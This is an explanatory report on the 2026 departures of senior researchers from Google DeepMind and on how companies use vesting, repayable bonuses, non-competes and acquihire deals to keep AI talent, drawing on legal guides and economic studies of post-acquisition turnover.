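Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. According to Nolan, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel also went to Anthropic. They had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, his prize-winning system for predicting protein structures.

Jumper didn't give a reason either. Kahn, who had interviewed him many times, doubted that he was mainly interested in money and thought he would leave only for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said that the company planned to do more in biology. Some people also felt that science had become a lower priority at Google DeepMind since ChatGPT. If Kahn is right, Jumper's departure is worse news for Google than a bidding war would be, because Google can't fix the problem just by paying more.

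Other well-known researchers had left before them. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn recalls a time when DeepMind boasted that nobody ever left.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on Monday, June 22, which Kahn attributes to the two departures. They may be part of the reason, but Fortune also reported around then that markets were falling worldwide as the Federal Reserve changed investors' expectations.

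The timing also makes it hard to attribute much of the fall to Shazeer. Investors could trade on the news about him on Thursday, June 18. Jumper made his announcement on Friday, when US markets were closed for Juneteenth, so investors could first react to it on Monday. A careful estimate would compare Alphabet's fall with those of similar technology companies on Thursday and Monday.

### The leadership changes of August 5

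On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He told staff he wanted time to focus on the "big picture" because he believed artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what humans can, was close.

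Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over its operations and the development of Gemini. He became a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that the changes brought the unit closer to the rest of Google and moved power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the unit would keep its own leadership and the freedom to choose its research.

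Dean and Vinyals' departures were reported the same day. They started Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, one of Google's most senior engineers, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Alphabet is a founding investor and will provide Discovery Loop with cloud computing, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

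Google therefore kept a financial interest in what Dean and Vinyals do next, and gained a customer for its cloud business. It had no similar arrangement with Shazeer, whose new employer competes directly with Gemini. His departure was probably the most harmful of the three to Google, although Dean had been there for 27 years and had influenced far more of the company.

Google said that Hassabis's change of job and the founding of Discovery Loop were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher, wrote that Gemini's leadership had left and that more people would follow. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% that day, which Nolan links to the announcement.

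Shazeer's departure may have encouraged the others by making them reconsider their own jobs, but no source says that it did. Four senior people normally need time to plan a company and agree on terms with investors, so Dean and Vinyals may have been considering their company before June. Google's problems with Gemini could also have caused each of these changes separately.

All three people who had led Gemini together in 2024 had now left or announced that they were leaving. Only Shazeer had come to the job through a license-and-hire deal. Dean had been at Google since 1999, and Vinyals had joined as an ordinary employee long before Gemini existed. This makes it harder to blame Shazeer's departure on the way Google hired him, because whatever was wrong at Google in the summer of 2026 also affected people who had spent most of their careers there.

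### Google's position since the departures

Google spent the rest of the summer trying to catch up. It released several smaller Flash models, but Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing in August, after Google had missed three deadlines for it. Engineers blamed the neglect of coding, and some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was partly responsible.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the strongest model Google had released by early August. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on both.

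Google had also tried to stop the departures with money. One engineer described large retention bonuses and share awards for some staff. But employees told Nolan that the deeper problem was exhaustion. One had long been working 60-hour weeks under constant pressure to catch up. Bonuses can keep people in such jobs for a while, but they don't reduce the hours, and each departure leaves more work for the remaining staff.

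Some of them also complained that Hassabis was distant and contrasted him with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on AI and was often in the office. Google disputed this, saying Hassabis was present and regularly visited California. Kavukcuoglu had been more involved than Hassabis in recent releases, so the August changes partly recognized how the unit already worked.

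Google released Gemini 4 in September 2026, about three months after Shazeer announced his departure. By December it was one of the strongest models available to the public, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. Google had largely caught up, at least for a time, without any of the three original co-leads. Gemini 4 may still include some of their work, since Google had begun training it by early August.

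Google was also in less danger than a smaller company would have been. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having excellent models, while Google earns most of its money elsewhere and has its own chips and a large cloud business. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI even if its models weren't the best. Google lost an exceptional researcher to a direct competitor, but it still had the money and staff to build a leading model without him.

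## How can a company pay a researcher to stay?

Companies can give researchers a financial reason to stay by spreading share awards over several years, holding back part of a founder's proceeds from a sale, or paying bonuses that researchers must repay if they leave early. This makes researchers more expensive to hire away, but a rival with enough money can cover their losses. California law also prevents Google from forbidding its employees to leave for OpenAI.

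### Vesting schedules and cliffs

Technology companies usually pay senior researchers partly in shares that vest over time. The standard schedule for startup employees is four years with a one-year cliff, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). An employee who leaves in the first year gets no shares. A quarter of the award vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in smaller steps. Companies use cliffs to avoid giving shares to people who leave quickly or do the job badly, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

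A one-year vesting cliff gives someone in their eleventh month a strong reason to wait, but it does nothing to keep them after the twelfth. Competition for AI researchers has made cliffs harder to impose. OpenAI shortened its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly made a similar change that summer, according to Fortune (2025). In December OpenAI dropped its cliff, so new employees start earning shares on their first day, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. This makes OpenAI easier to leave in the first year, but also easier to join, because a researcher who gives up unvested shares elsewhere no longer has to wait for new ones.

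Google and Meta have attracted researchers by shortening the whole vesting schedule. They have offered large packages of stock options that people can turn into cash, sometimes within months, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. These packages give researchers a reason to stay for only a short time. A $100 million award that vests evenly over four years leaves $75 million unvested after one year, while the same award spread over one year leaves nothing. The employer then has to make another award or hope that the researcher likes the job enough to stay.

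Some contracts also speed up vesting after certain events. Orrick (2026) describes two versions, which are most common for founders and senior executives. Single-trigger acceleration requires only one event, such as dismissal without cause or, in some contracts, the sale of the company. Double-trigger acceleration normally requires both a sale and a dismissal. A single trigger that depends only on a sale is a problem for a buyer, because the founder's unvested shares vest just when the buyer wants the founder to stay.

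### Sale proceeds, earn-outs and repayable bonuses

A buyer can hold back part of a founder's sale proceeds until the founder has stayed for an agreed time, which lawyers call re-vesting. According to Orrick, buyers usually limit re-vesting to founders and early employees who own large stakes, and they add new share awards. Re-vesting is the most direct way to stop a founder from taking the money and leaving, but founders have good reason to resist it. They may have earned those shares years earlier and would risk losing them if the new job went badly.

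Tax can give founders another reason to resist pay that depends on staying. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a law review article about license-and-hire deals, explains that money for a founder's shares normally counts as a capital gain and money for work counts as income. If the founder has to keep working to receive the money, the tax authorities may treat it as income, depending on the wording of the deal. The top federal rates are 20% on long-term capital gains and 37% on income, a difference of $68 million on $400 million.

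*Three key points for maximizing the value of acquihires*, a guide from the law firm DLA Piper (2025), suggests combining earn-outs, which depend on later results, with payments for reaching milestones and for staying a certain time. Earn-outs fit ordinary acquisitions better than license-and-hire deals, because the targets are usually the startup's own sales or products, and in a license-and-hire deal the founder leaves the startup. Google would have had to set targets for a founder's work on Gemini, where results depend on thousands of other people. Targets also stop being a reason to stay if the founder reaches them early or they come to look impossible.

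Companies can also pay a bonus upfront and demand it back from anyone who leaves before a certain date. This was common for both new hires and existing employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). A California law, Assembly Bill 692, has banned most such repayment clauses in contracts signed since January 1, 2026.

California law still allows repayable sign-on bonuses under strict conditions, listed in Cooley's *Action Required for Many Employers as New California Law Restricts Sign-On Bonuses* (2025). The repayment period can't exceed two years, and the amount owed must shrink in proportion to the time served. The employer can't charge interest and must let the employee choose to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead. A researcher who received $100 million on joining and left after 22 months would therefore owe at most about $8 million. The exception covers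 only bonuses paid at the start of a job, so an employer generally has to pay a current employee's retention bonus after they have stayed.

The law doesn't apply to older contracts, so it wouldn't have stopped Google from putting a stricter clause in Shazeer's 2024 contract. No published account mentions such a clause.

### A simple model of staying or leaving

A researcher can be expected to stay if:

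**new pay + unvested pay + non-money value of the job ≥ rival's pay + non-money value of the rival's job**

New pay is what the current employer would give for future work, beyond what it has already promised. The non-money value of a job is the pay a researcher would give up for its other attractions, such as interesting problems or good colleagues. Money the researcher has already received appears on neither side, because they keep it whether they stay or go.

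In an invented example, a founder gets $400 million from a license-and-hire deal. The buyer can pay it all at closing or have it vest in equal monthly amounts over two or four years. The table shows how much the founder would lose by leaving.

| Invented schedule for $400 million | After 12 months | After 22 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paid at closing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vests over two years | $200 million | $33 million | $0 |
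| Vests over four years | $300 million | $217 million | $100 million |

The size of each payment matters too. If the two-year schedule paid out only once a year, the founder would still have $200 million at stake after 22 months. But they could collect it by staying two more months, so the employer would gain little time.

Suppose that after 22 months the employer offers new pay worth $40 million, a rival offers $60 million, and the founder likes both jobs equally. If the founder received everything at closing, they leave for the extra $20 million. Staying is worth $73 million with the two-year schedule and $257 million with the four-year schedule, so the founder stays in both cases.

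The rival can solve this by adding $217 million to its offer to replace what the founder would forfeit. The founder then leaves for $277 million. The four-year schedule raised the lowest offer that would succeed from just over $40 million to just over $257 million, but it didn't prevent the move. Some rivals could afford this. OpenAI has reportedly reserved $50 billion for stock awards, and $217 million is about 0.4% of that.

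A rival would probably compensate the founder for the loss with shares that have their own vesting schedule, so the founder would have to trust that the new job will last. The rival might therefore have to offer somewhat more than $217 million.

The vesting schedule may matter even less if the employer can make a counteroffer. Suppose keeping the founder is worth $300 million to the employer and hiring them is worth $350 million to the rival. If nothing is unvested, the employer would bid up to $300 million in new pay and lose. If $217 million is unvested, the employer already owes that amount if the founder stays, so it would add at most $83 million and still lose. The schedule matters more when the employer hears about the offer too late to respond.

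Even then, the employer is better off than if it had paid the whole $400 million at closing, because it keeps the $217 million and can spend it on other researchers. But a founder who accepts a four-year schedule is taking a risk and would probably ask for more than $400 million in return.

### Wealth and shares in a lab about to go public

The formula counts every dollar equally, but a dollar usually matters less to someone who already has a lot of money. Suppose researchers care about the percentage by which their wealth grows. Another $33 million multiplies the wealth of someone with $1 million by 34. It adds only about 4% for someone with $800 million, an amount within the range Shazeer reportedly received for his Character.AI shares.

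A large payment at closing can therefore make later retention pay less effective. It also makes a rival's money less attractive, so a very rich researcher's choice depends more on what the two jobs offer besides money.

Rich researchers still care about money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, said even clients with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some researchers also worry that they will have less bargaining power once AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, a large offer now may be worth taking even for someone who doesn't need the money.

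Shares in a company that is about to go public also complicate the model, because their value can grow faster than almost any retention award. Suppose the rival in the invented example offers shares worth $150 million at its latest private valuation. Staying is worth $257 million, so the founder would lose by moving if the share price never changed, but would gain if it rose by a little over 70%. If the price tripled, the shares would be worth $450 million. An employer that has promised a fixed amount of cash can't match that growth without making a new offer.

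The shares could also fall. OpenAI was already aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), so a researcher who joined at around that price could not count on another tripling. Researchers who joined earlier have a stronger reason to stay if their unvested shares have become much more valuable since they accepted them. Rapid growth therefore helps a company recruit and keep researchers, at least until the shares vest and employees can sell.

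### Non-competes in California

A company could avoid much of this expense if it could bar departing researchers from working for its rivals. California, where Google and OpenAI are based, doesn't allow this for ordinary employees. With a few exceptions, state law voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession. Freshfields' *Non Competes in California* (2025) explains that the state's supreme court rejected even narrow non-competes in 2008. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for an employer to sign a void non-compete with someone who works in California. The employee can sue, and if they win, the employer must pay their legal fees.

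One of the exceptions matters for deals like Google's. A person who sells a business can promise the buyer not to compete with it, on several conditions:

- The seller must give up their whole stake or sell the business's goodwill, meaning its reputation and customer relationships.
- The promise can cover only the area where the business operated.
- The buyer must go on running a similar business.

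Freshfields adds that lawyers generally think a California court would accept a promise not to compete for at most three or four years after the sale. A founder who owned less than 1% of the company probably couldn't make a binding promise, and unexercised stock options don't count as ownership. DLA Piper warns buyers that closing the acquired business could make the promise unenforceable.

If Google had bought Character.AI outright, it could have asked Shazeer for such a promise. He owned a large stake, and he announced his move to OpenAI less than two years after the deal. A court would have had to decide whether his work at OpenAI was similar enough to Character.AI's business for the promise to apply. The promise could not have made him work for Google, but it might have kept him from joining its main rival for another year or more.

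Google's decision to license Character.AI's technology may have deprived it of its best chance of a valid non-compete with Shazeer. Character.AI itself bought back his stake and kept running its own business, so Google would have had trouble showing that it was the buyer. The same structure probably let Google avoid a merger review.

Buyers elsewhere in the United States can get more protection. In January 2026, a Delaware court enforced a five-year non-compete against a founder who had sold his company for $450 million, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The court found that the buyer had bargained for that protection because the founder had the customer relationships and technical knowledge to compete with the company.

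### Non-competes and paid leave in Britain

US companies mostly try to keep founders with a "carrot", while British companies rely more on a "stick", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. British courts enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect an employer's legitimate interests. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has used non-competes.

Former employees told Business Insider that researchers on important projects such as Gemini often had six-month non-competes, and that senior researchers could have one for a year, according to TechSpot. Some spent the time on garden leave, during which they received full pay but could not work for a competitor. Google defended the terms as standard, while critics said they might push researchers to move abroad, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

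After a year away, much of what a researcher knows about the newest AI models would be out of date, so a rival would probably pay less for them. The researcher may also not want to leave the field for that long. But DeepMind has to pay someone who does no work during that year, and a person who stays only to avoid the wait may not work very hard.

Garden leave can make leaving more profitable if the contract lets shares keep vesting until the job formally ends, which can be 12 months after the employee gives notice. Under the four-year schedule in the invented example, that year would be worth another $100 million. The law firm Slaughter and May advises employers to check that they can stop vesting as soon as someone gives notice.

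### Trade secrets and Apple's suit against OpenAI

Trade-secret law protects confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. It lets an employee join a competitor but not take or use the former employer's secrets. California companies rely on it partly because they can't use non-competes.

In the most prominent recent case in the AI industry, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on July 10, 2026. Apple accused the two employees of systematically stealing confidential data about unreleased products and suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple also alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get secrets out of job applicants. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to discourage people from leaving by treating ordinary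 job interviews as theft.

The number of people OpenAI hired doesn't itself help Apple's trade secrets case. According to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if it used confidential documents they brought with them.

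In October OpenAI agreed not to use information Apple says was stolen and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Edward Davila, the federal judge in the case, then said he was "highly likely" to order former Apple employees at OpenAI not to use Apple's secrets. He was more doubtful about Apple's request to search every device and archive that held them, which he called a "huge ask". Later that month he ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices, according to *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (AppleInsider, 2026).

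OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI told the court that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

Apple would not get its employees back even if it won its whole case. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Apple is suing for damages and court orders under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. The act doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a new job, and any conditions a judge places on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely on what they know.

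Trade secret law is also hard to apply to someone like Shazeer. He can take his general skill at designing neural networks to OpenAI, but not a file of unpublished results from Gemini. His knowledge that an idea had failed at Google could also count as a secret, but Google would struggle to prove he had used it, because the only evidence might be that OpenAI never ran a particular experiment. There is no report that Google has accused him of taking anything.

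### Computing power, authority and freedom

An employer has some control over what a job offers besides money. According to Axios, top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to use the technical approach they prefer.

Computing power matters because a researcher can't test a new design without it, and even the largest AI companies run short. Kahn and Goldman explain that these companies need the same chips for research, for training new models and for serving customers. A researcher might therefore value a guaranteed supply for their own experiments more than a bonus, and a smaller rival might be unable to match it. Google should be well placed to offer this because it designs its own AI chips. But it would have to take those chips from customers or other researchers, who might then have a reason to leave too.

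Authority can have drawbacks, so a researcher rewarded with a large team to manage may not want it. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders in about a year. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that an early group of departures was mainly about money. But Lilian Weng, who left in mid-2026, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

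Promises of authority are also easy to break, since a company can reorganize at any time. Some founders negotiate "good reason" clauses, which pay them if they resign after a major change in their role or pay, according to LexBlog. These clauses make promises about a founder's role more believable, but they also mean that a reorganization can give the founder a financial reason to resign.

Freedom to publish also attracts researchers, especially those from universities, where reputations depend on papers. By April 2025 Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. An analysis by the data company Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing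 its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

The rules probably explain only a small part of it. The ratio also falls when a company hires fewer people, so it doesn't directly measure how many leave. 60% of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep much of their best work secret, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose them.

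Researchers also want different kinds of freedom. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products for Google. Shazeer had the opposite complaint in 2021, when Google wouldn't release a chatbot he had built. Google's later focus on products probably made it more attractive to people like him but gave some of DeepMind's scientists a reason to leave.

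## Do employees who arrive through an acquisition stay as long as others?

People who join a company through an acquisition leave sooner, on average, than similar people it hired directly. In the main US study, about a third of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of direct hires. The gap was much smaller by the third year, when about half of the direct hires had left too. But these studies mostly cover ordinary staff, who had no say in the sale, so they are a poor guide to a founder like Shazeer, who negotiated his own return. Economists have also shown how a buyer can profit from such a deal in ways that don't depend on employees staying long.

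### Kim's study of startup acquisitions

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census Bureau records to follow the staff of 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. The records show which employer paid each worker each quarter. Kim compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million experienced workers the same buyers hired through ordinary recruitment in the same year. The two groups were similar in earnings, age and gender.

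In the first year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Somers's article *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* gives 33% because it describes an earlier draft, "Predictable Exodus". The table shows what happened over three years, after Kim adjusted for differences between the workers and between the companies. Its figures for acquired workers are the rate for ordinary hires plus Kim's estimated gap.

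| Share who had left | Ordinary hires | Acquired workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year 1 | 11% | 33% | 22 points |
| By year 2 | 35% | 49% | 14 points |
| By year 3 | 52% | 61% | 9 points |

All of the extra departures came in the first year. Of the acquired workers who stayed past that year, about 58% were still there two years later, compared with 54% of the ordinary hires. Kim's explanation is that people quickly find out whether a new employer suits them, and those it suits tend to stay.

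Shazeer doesn't fit this pattern of early departures. Kim counts someone as gone in a calendar year only if the company paid them nothing that year. Shazeer joined Google in 2024 and stayed into 2026, so he would count as gone only in year 3. By then, most acquired workers and about half of ordinary hires had left.

The records don't show whether people quit or lost their jobs, and a buyer may dismiss staff it never wanted. To limit this problem, Kim left out anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. People who left were about equally likely to become unemployed in both groups, which suggests that dismissals don't explain most of the gap. The gap also wasn't larger at startups with patents, though it probably would have been if buyers had often taken the technology and fired the staff.

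### Senior staff and small acquihires

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés and also found that acquired employees leave sooner. They studied acquisitions of venture-backed technology companies over two decades and matched each acquired employee with a similar person the same buyer hired directly that year. Acquired employees stayed for 1.75 years and direct hires for 3.1, according to a summary by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2023) in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*. Shazeer announced his departure after almost 1.9 years, which is close to the usual stay for acquired employees.

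The gap was wider for senior employees and people with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in important executive, technical and sales jobs. This is a problem for a company that buys a startup to get its best people.

Kim describes high earners as especially likely to leave after an acquisition, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap in departure rates between acquired workers and ordinary hires was about 2.5 points wider among the best-paid quarter of staff in years 2 and 3, but no wider in year 1. Kim suggests that these people may have been waiting for their first shares to vest. However, the paper's estimates also show that well-paid acquired workers were slightly less likely to leave than other acquired workers. High pay generally kept people in their jobs, but less effectively after an acquisition.

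Buyers seem to keep more of the workers when they buy a very small company for its people. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study by Chatterji and Patro of 98 technology acquihires from 2009 to 2013. The average deal brought in about six workers. Across the deals, 90% of workers stayed more than a year, about the same as the ordinary hires in Kim's study. These buyers had probably chosen the people they wanted and given them good reasons to stay. But the study had no comparison group, and it relied on press releases and internet searches, which could easily miss unsuccessful deals.

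Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025) apply these results to AI in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, an economic consulting firm's review of both ordinary acquihires and license-and-hire deals. They argue that high turnover among senior staff makes it harder for one company to hold on to expertise in AI, where a few people have much of the important knowledge. This is plausible, but the turnover studies they cite are about acquisitions. People who move in a license-and-hire deal accept individual job offers, so they may behave more like ordinary hires.

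### Whether a lack of choice explains the gap

Kim's main explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while founders and investors make that choice for acquired workers. Someone who applies to a large company has presumably accepted its rules and slower pace, unlike someone whose startup it bought. One former startup employee told Kim that the buyer's internal processes took months to learn and that its priority was "minimizing mistakes".

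To test this, Kim looked at where people who left each company before the acquisition went next. If many had moved to young companies, Kim treated the company as more like a startup. Kim counted a worker as mismatched if their previous employer was more like a startup than the buyer was.

A mismatch raised the share of acquired workers who left in the first year by about 8 percentage points. The effect was less than 1 point for ordinary hires, although they were just as likely to have a mismatch. This supports Kim's explanation, because both groups made a similar move but only the ordinary hires chose it.

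Mismatch explains only part of the gap. Acquired workers without a mismatch were about 17 points more likely than ordinary hires to leave in the first year. Since 56% of acquired workers had a mismatch, mismatch accounts for roughly a fifth of the first-year gap and about half of the gap by year 3. The rest could come from things Kim's measure does not capture, such as a new boss or a less interesting project.

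Money could be another cause. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart, one of the two researchers behind the résumé study, gave two reasons for the higher turnover. People who chose a startup may not suit a large company, and many can afford to leave because they have just been paid for their shares. Kim doubts that money was the main cause in the Census data, because founders usually receive most of the gains and the study excluded them.

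Among companies that bought several startups, each earlier acquisition reduced the effect of a mismatch on departures by about 1 point. At that rate the effect would disappear after four to six deals, and Google has bought dozens of startups. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, Kim (2024) also reports that the gap was smaller if the founders stayed, the workers had been at the startup longer, or the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

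The Character.AI researchers had one of these advantages at first, because both founders moved to Google with them. But Google hired them to work on Gemini, not to continue as a separate company. Shazeer's departure may have made the others more likely to leave.

### Founders who negotiate their own return

A lack of choice doesn't explain Shazeer's departure from Google. He ran Character.AI and agreed to return to a company he knew better than almost any ordinary hire could. In this respect he was more like a job applicant than an employee whose company is sold without their knowledge.

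Stuart's point about money fits Shazeer much better, since selling his shares made him rich enough to leave whenever he wanted. But he took another demanding job at a large company, so the money probably made leaving easier without being the reason he left.

Kim excluded founders because they usually help decide whether to sell. The results were similar when founders and the earliest employees were included, but together they made up only 13% of acquired workers, so founders could behave quite differently without changing the average much.

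In *Acqui-hires*, Boyacioglu, Ozdemir and Karim (2024) studied founders directly. They found that buyers were more likely to keep the team together and give the founder a senior position when the startup's knowledge was disruptive, meaning that it could upset existing ways of doing things. Founders tended to leave early when the way the buyer absorbed the team didn't suit the team's knowledge, such as when a buyer splits up a team with disruptive knowledge.

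Google gave Shazeer a senior position as a co-lead of Gemini. It is less clear whether his team stayed together. If the team broke up, that would only weakly explain his departure, because a founder who mainly wants to work with his old team has little reason to join OpenAI without it.

### Why companies pay investors as well as employees

Stuart began his research because he suspected that large companies were overpaying for talent that soon left. It would be cheaper to offer a startup's engineers jobs and pay its investors nothing. In California, where non-competes are generally void, the engineers would be free to accept.

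Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, buyers and lawyers to find out why companies didn't simply do this. Their main answer is that Silicon Valley has informal rules about how to leave a startup:

1. If the engineers take jobs elsewhere and the startup collapses, its investors lose their money.
2. Investors may then refuse to back those engineers again and may warn other people about them.
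3. Engineers who might want to start another company therefore prefer a deal that pays the investors.
4. The buyer pays for the startup because this makes it easier to get the team.

In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), Coyle gives three reasons for acquihires, the first being that engineers want to keep a good reputation with investors. Coyle and Polsky write in their article that tax rules and the way people perceive gains and losses also make an acquihire seem cheaper.

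This theory helps explain why Google paid Character.AI's investors at all, but not how much it paid. Coyle and Polsky expected that investors would come to get roughly their money back, but those who invested in Character.AI in March 2023 received about 2.5 times what they put in. Other companies were interested in the startup, and its investors presumably had some power to hold up the license, so they could ask for more.

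According to *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025), in a license-and-hire deal employees leave en masse and the buyer makes "a cloaked payoff to the startup's investors". Fridman (2026) argues that regulators should treat these deals as asset purchases, which would bring them under merger review.

None of this requires the engineers to stay for long. The payment to investors makes it possible to hire the team, but it gives the engineers no reason to stay after the investors have been paid.

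### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

A buyer may also pay for people because it fears what a competitor could do with them. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, built a mathematical model of this motive. Two companies compete with each other, and a startup operates in a different market, so neither company is trying to eliminate a competing product. The model works like this:

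1. One company finds the startup first and learns whether its team would be a good or a poor match. It buys the startup if the match is good.
2. If the match is poor, the team would add less to the company's profits than the startup costs, so the purchase by itself loses money.
3. If the company doesn't buy, its competitor may find the startup next. The competitor might be a good match and become much stronger.
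4. The company therefore buys a poorly matched team if:

**chance that the competitor is a good match × profit lost if the competitor gets the team ≥ loss on the purchase**

Suppose a startup costs $3 billion and its team would add only $2 billion to the buyer's profits, so the purchase loses $1 billion. Suppose also that the buyer would lose $4 billion if a well-matched competitor got the team instead. Buying is then worthwhile if there is at least a 25% chance of that happening.

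Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, because the team would be more productive elsewhere. In a version of their model with a possible recession, it can also make jobs less secure, because companies hire more people this way and may later lay more of them off. Those layoffs could explain some of the turnover after acquisitions, but not why someone would resign to take a better job.

Talent hoarding doesn't describe Google's deal very well. Google made Shazeer a co-lead of Gemini, so it presumably considered him a good match. The model also works best for young, little-known startups that one company discovers before the others. Hoarding becomes less likely if several buyers already know about the startup, its founder can demand a large share of the gains, or there are many competitors. Character.AI had millions of users, Shazeer was famous, and several companies were building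 similar models.

Still, Google may have paid more because it wanted to keep Shazeer from rivals. Keeping someone from rivals works only while they stay, because people, unlike patents, can take their skills to a competitor.

### Buying out the other employer

Bar-Isaac and colleagues explain the payment to investors differently. In their model, a large company pays a startup's owners to avoid competing with the startup for its employees. This gives the company monopsony power, meaning it has so little competition for workers that it can pay them lower wages.

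In a hypothetical example, an engineer's work is worth $10 million at a large company or $8 million at a startup. The engineer likes the startup enough to accept $1 million less in pay to stay there, and would work at either company for as little as $2 million if the other weren't making offers.

1. If the large company tries to hire the engineer directly, the startup will bid up to $8 million. The large company must beat that and also make up for the $1 million of enjoyment, so it pays $9 million and makes a profit of $1 million.
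2. If it buys the startup instead, it pays the owners the $6 million profit they would have made by keeping the engineer at $2 million.
3. The engineer no longer has another offer and accepts $2 million from the large company.
4. The large company has paid $8 million in total and makes a profit of $2 million. The engineer gets $7 million less than in a bidding war.

The purchase can happen even when the engineer should have stayed at the startup. If their work were worth $8.5 million at the large company, the company would lose money by paying the $9 million needed to hire them directly, but it could profit by buying the startup for $6 million.

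The model also suggests why turnover is high. People who especially enjoy working at startups are hard for large companies to hire directly, so these companies are more likely to get them through acquisitions, and they may later leave for another startup. This fits *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020), in which Kim used the same kind of Census data and found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired employees founded companies.

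Bar-Isaac and colleagues extend their earlier argument to license-and-hire deals in *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (PYMNTS, 2025). The startup survives such a deal but may stop competing for the people the buyer wants. Character.AI stopped developing its own large models, so it was no longer a realistic employer for researchers who wanted to build them.

The model probably fits some of those researchers better than it fits Shazeer. It assumes that few other companies can use the employee's skills, and Shazeer could have worked at almost any leading AI company. He also owned a large part of the startup, so he received much of the money that went to its owners. Caminade and colleagues cite the economist Luis Garicano, who doubts that these deals hold down pay for the best AI researchers, since so many companies will pay them very large amounts.

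### How far the results apply to famous researchers

The workers in Kim's study were very different from Shazeer. A typical acquired worker earned about $56,000 a year, and few could have expected the head of a competing company to recruit them. Only 6% of the startups were software companies, and the acquisitions all took place in 2011 or earlier.

Better outside offers should make famous researchers more likely to leave, and Ng and Stuart's results for senior staff support this. But famous researchers hired directly get such offers too. They and those who arrive through acquisitions might both leave often and at similar rates, as the departures of Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals suggest.

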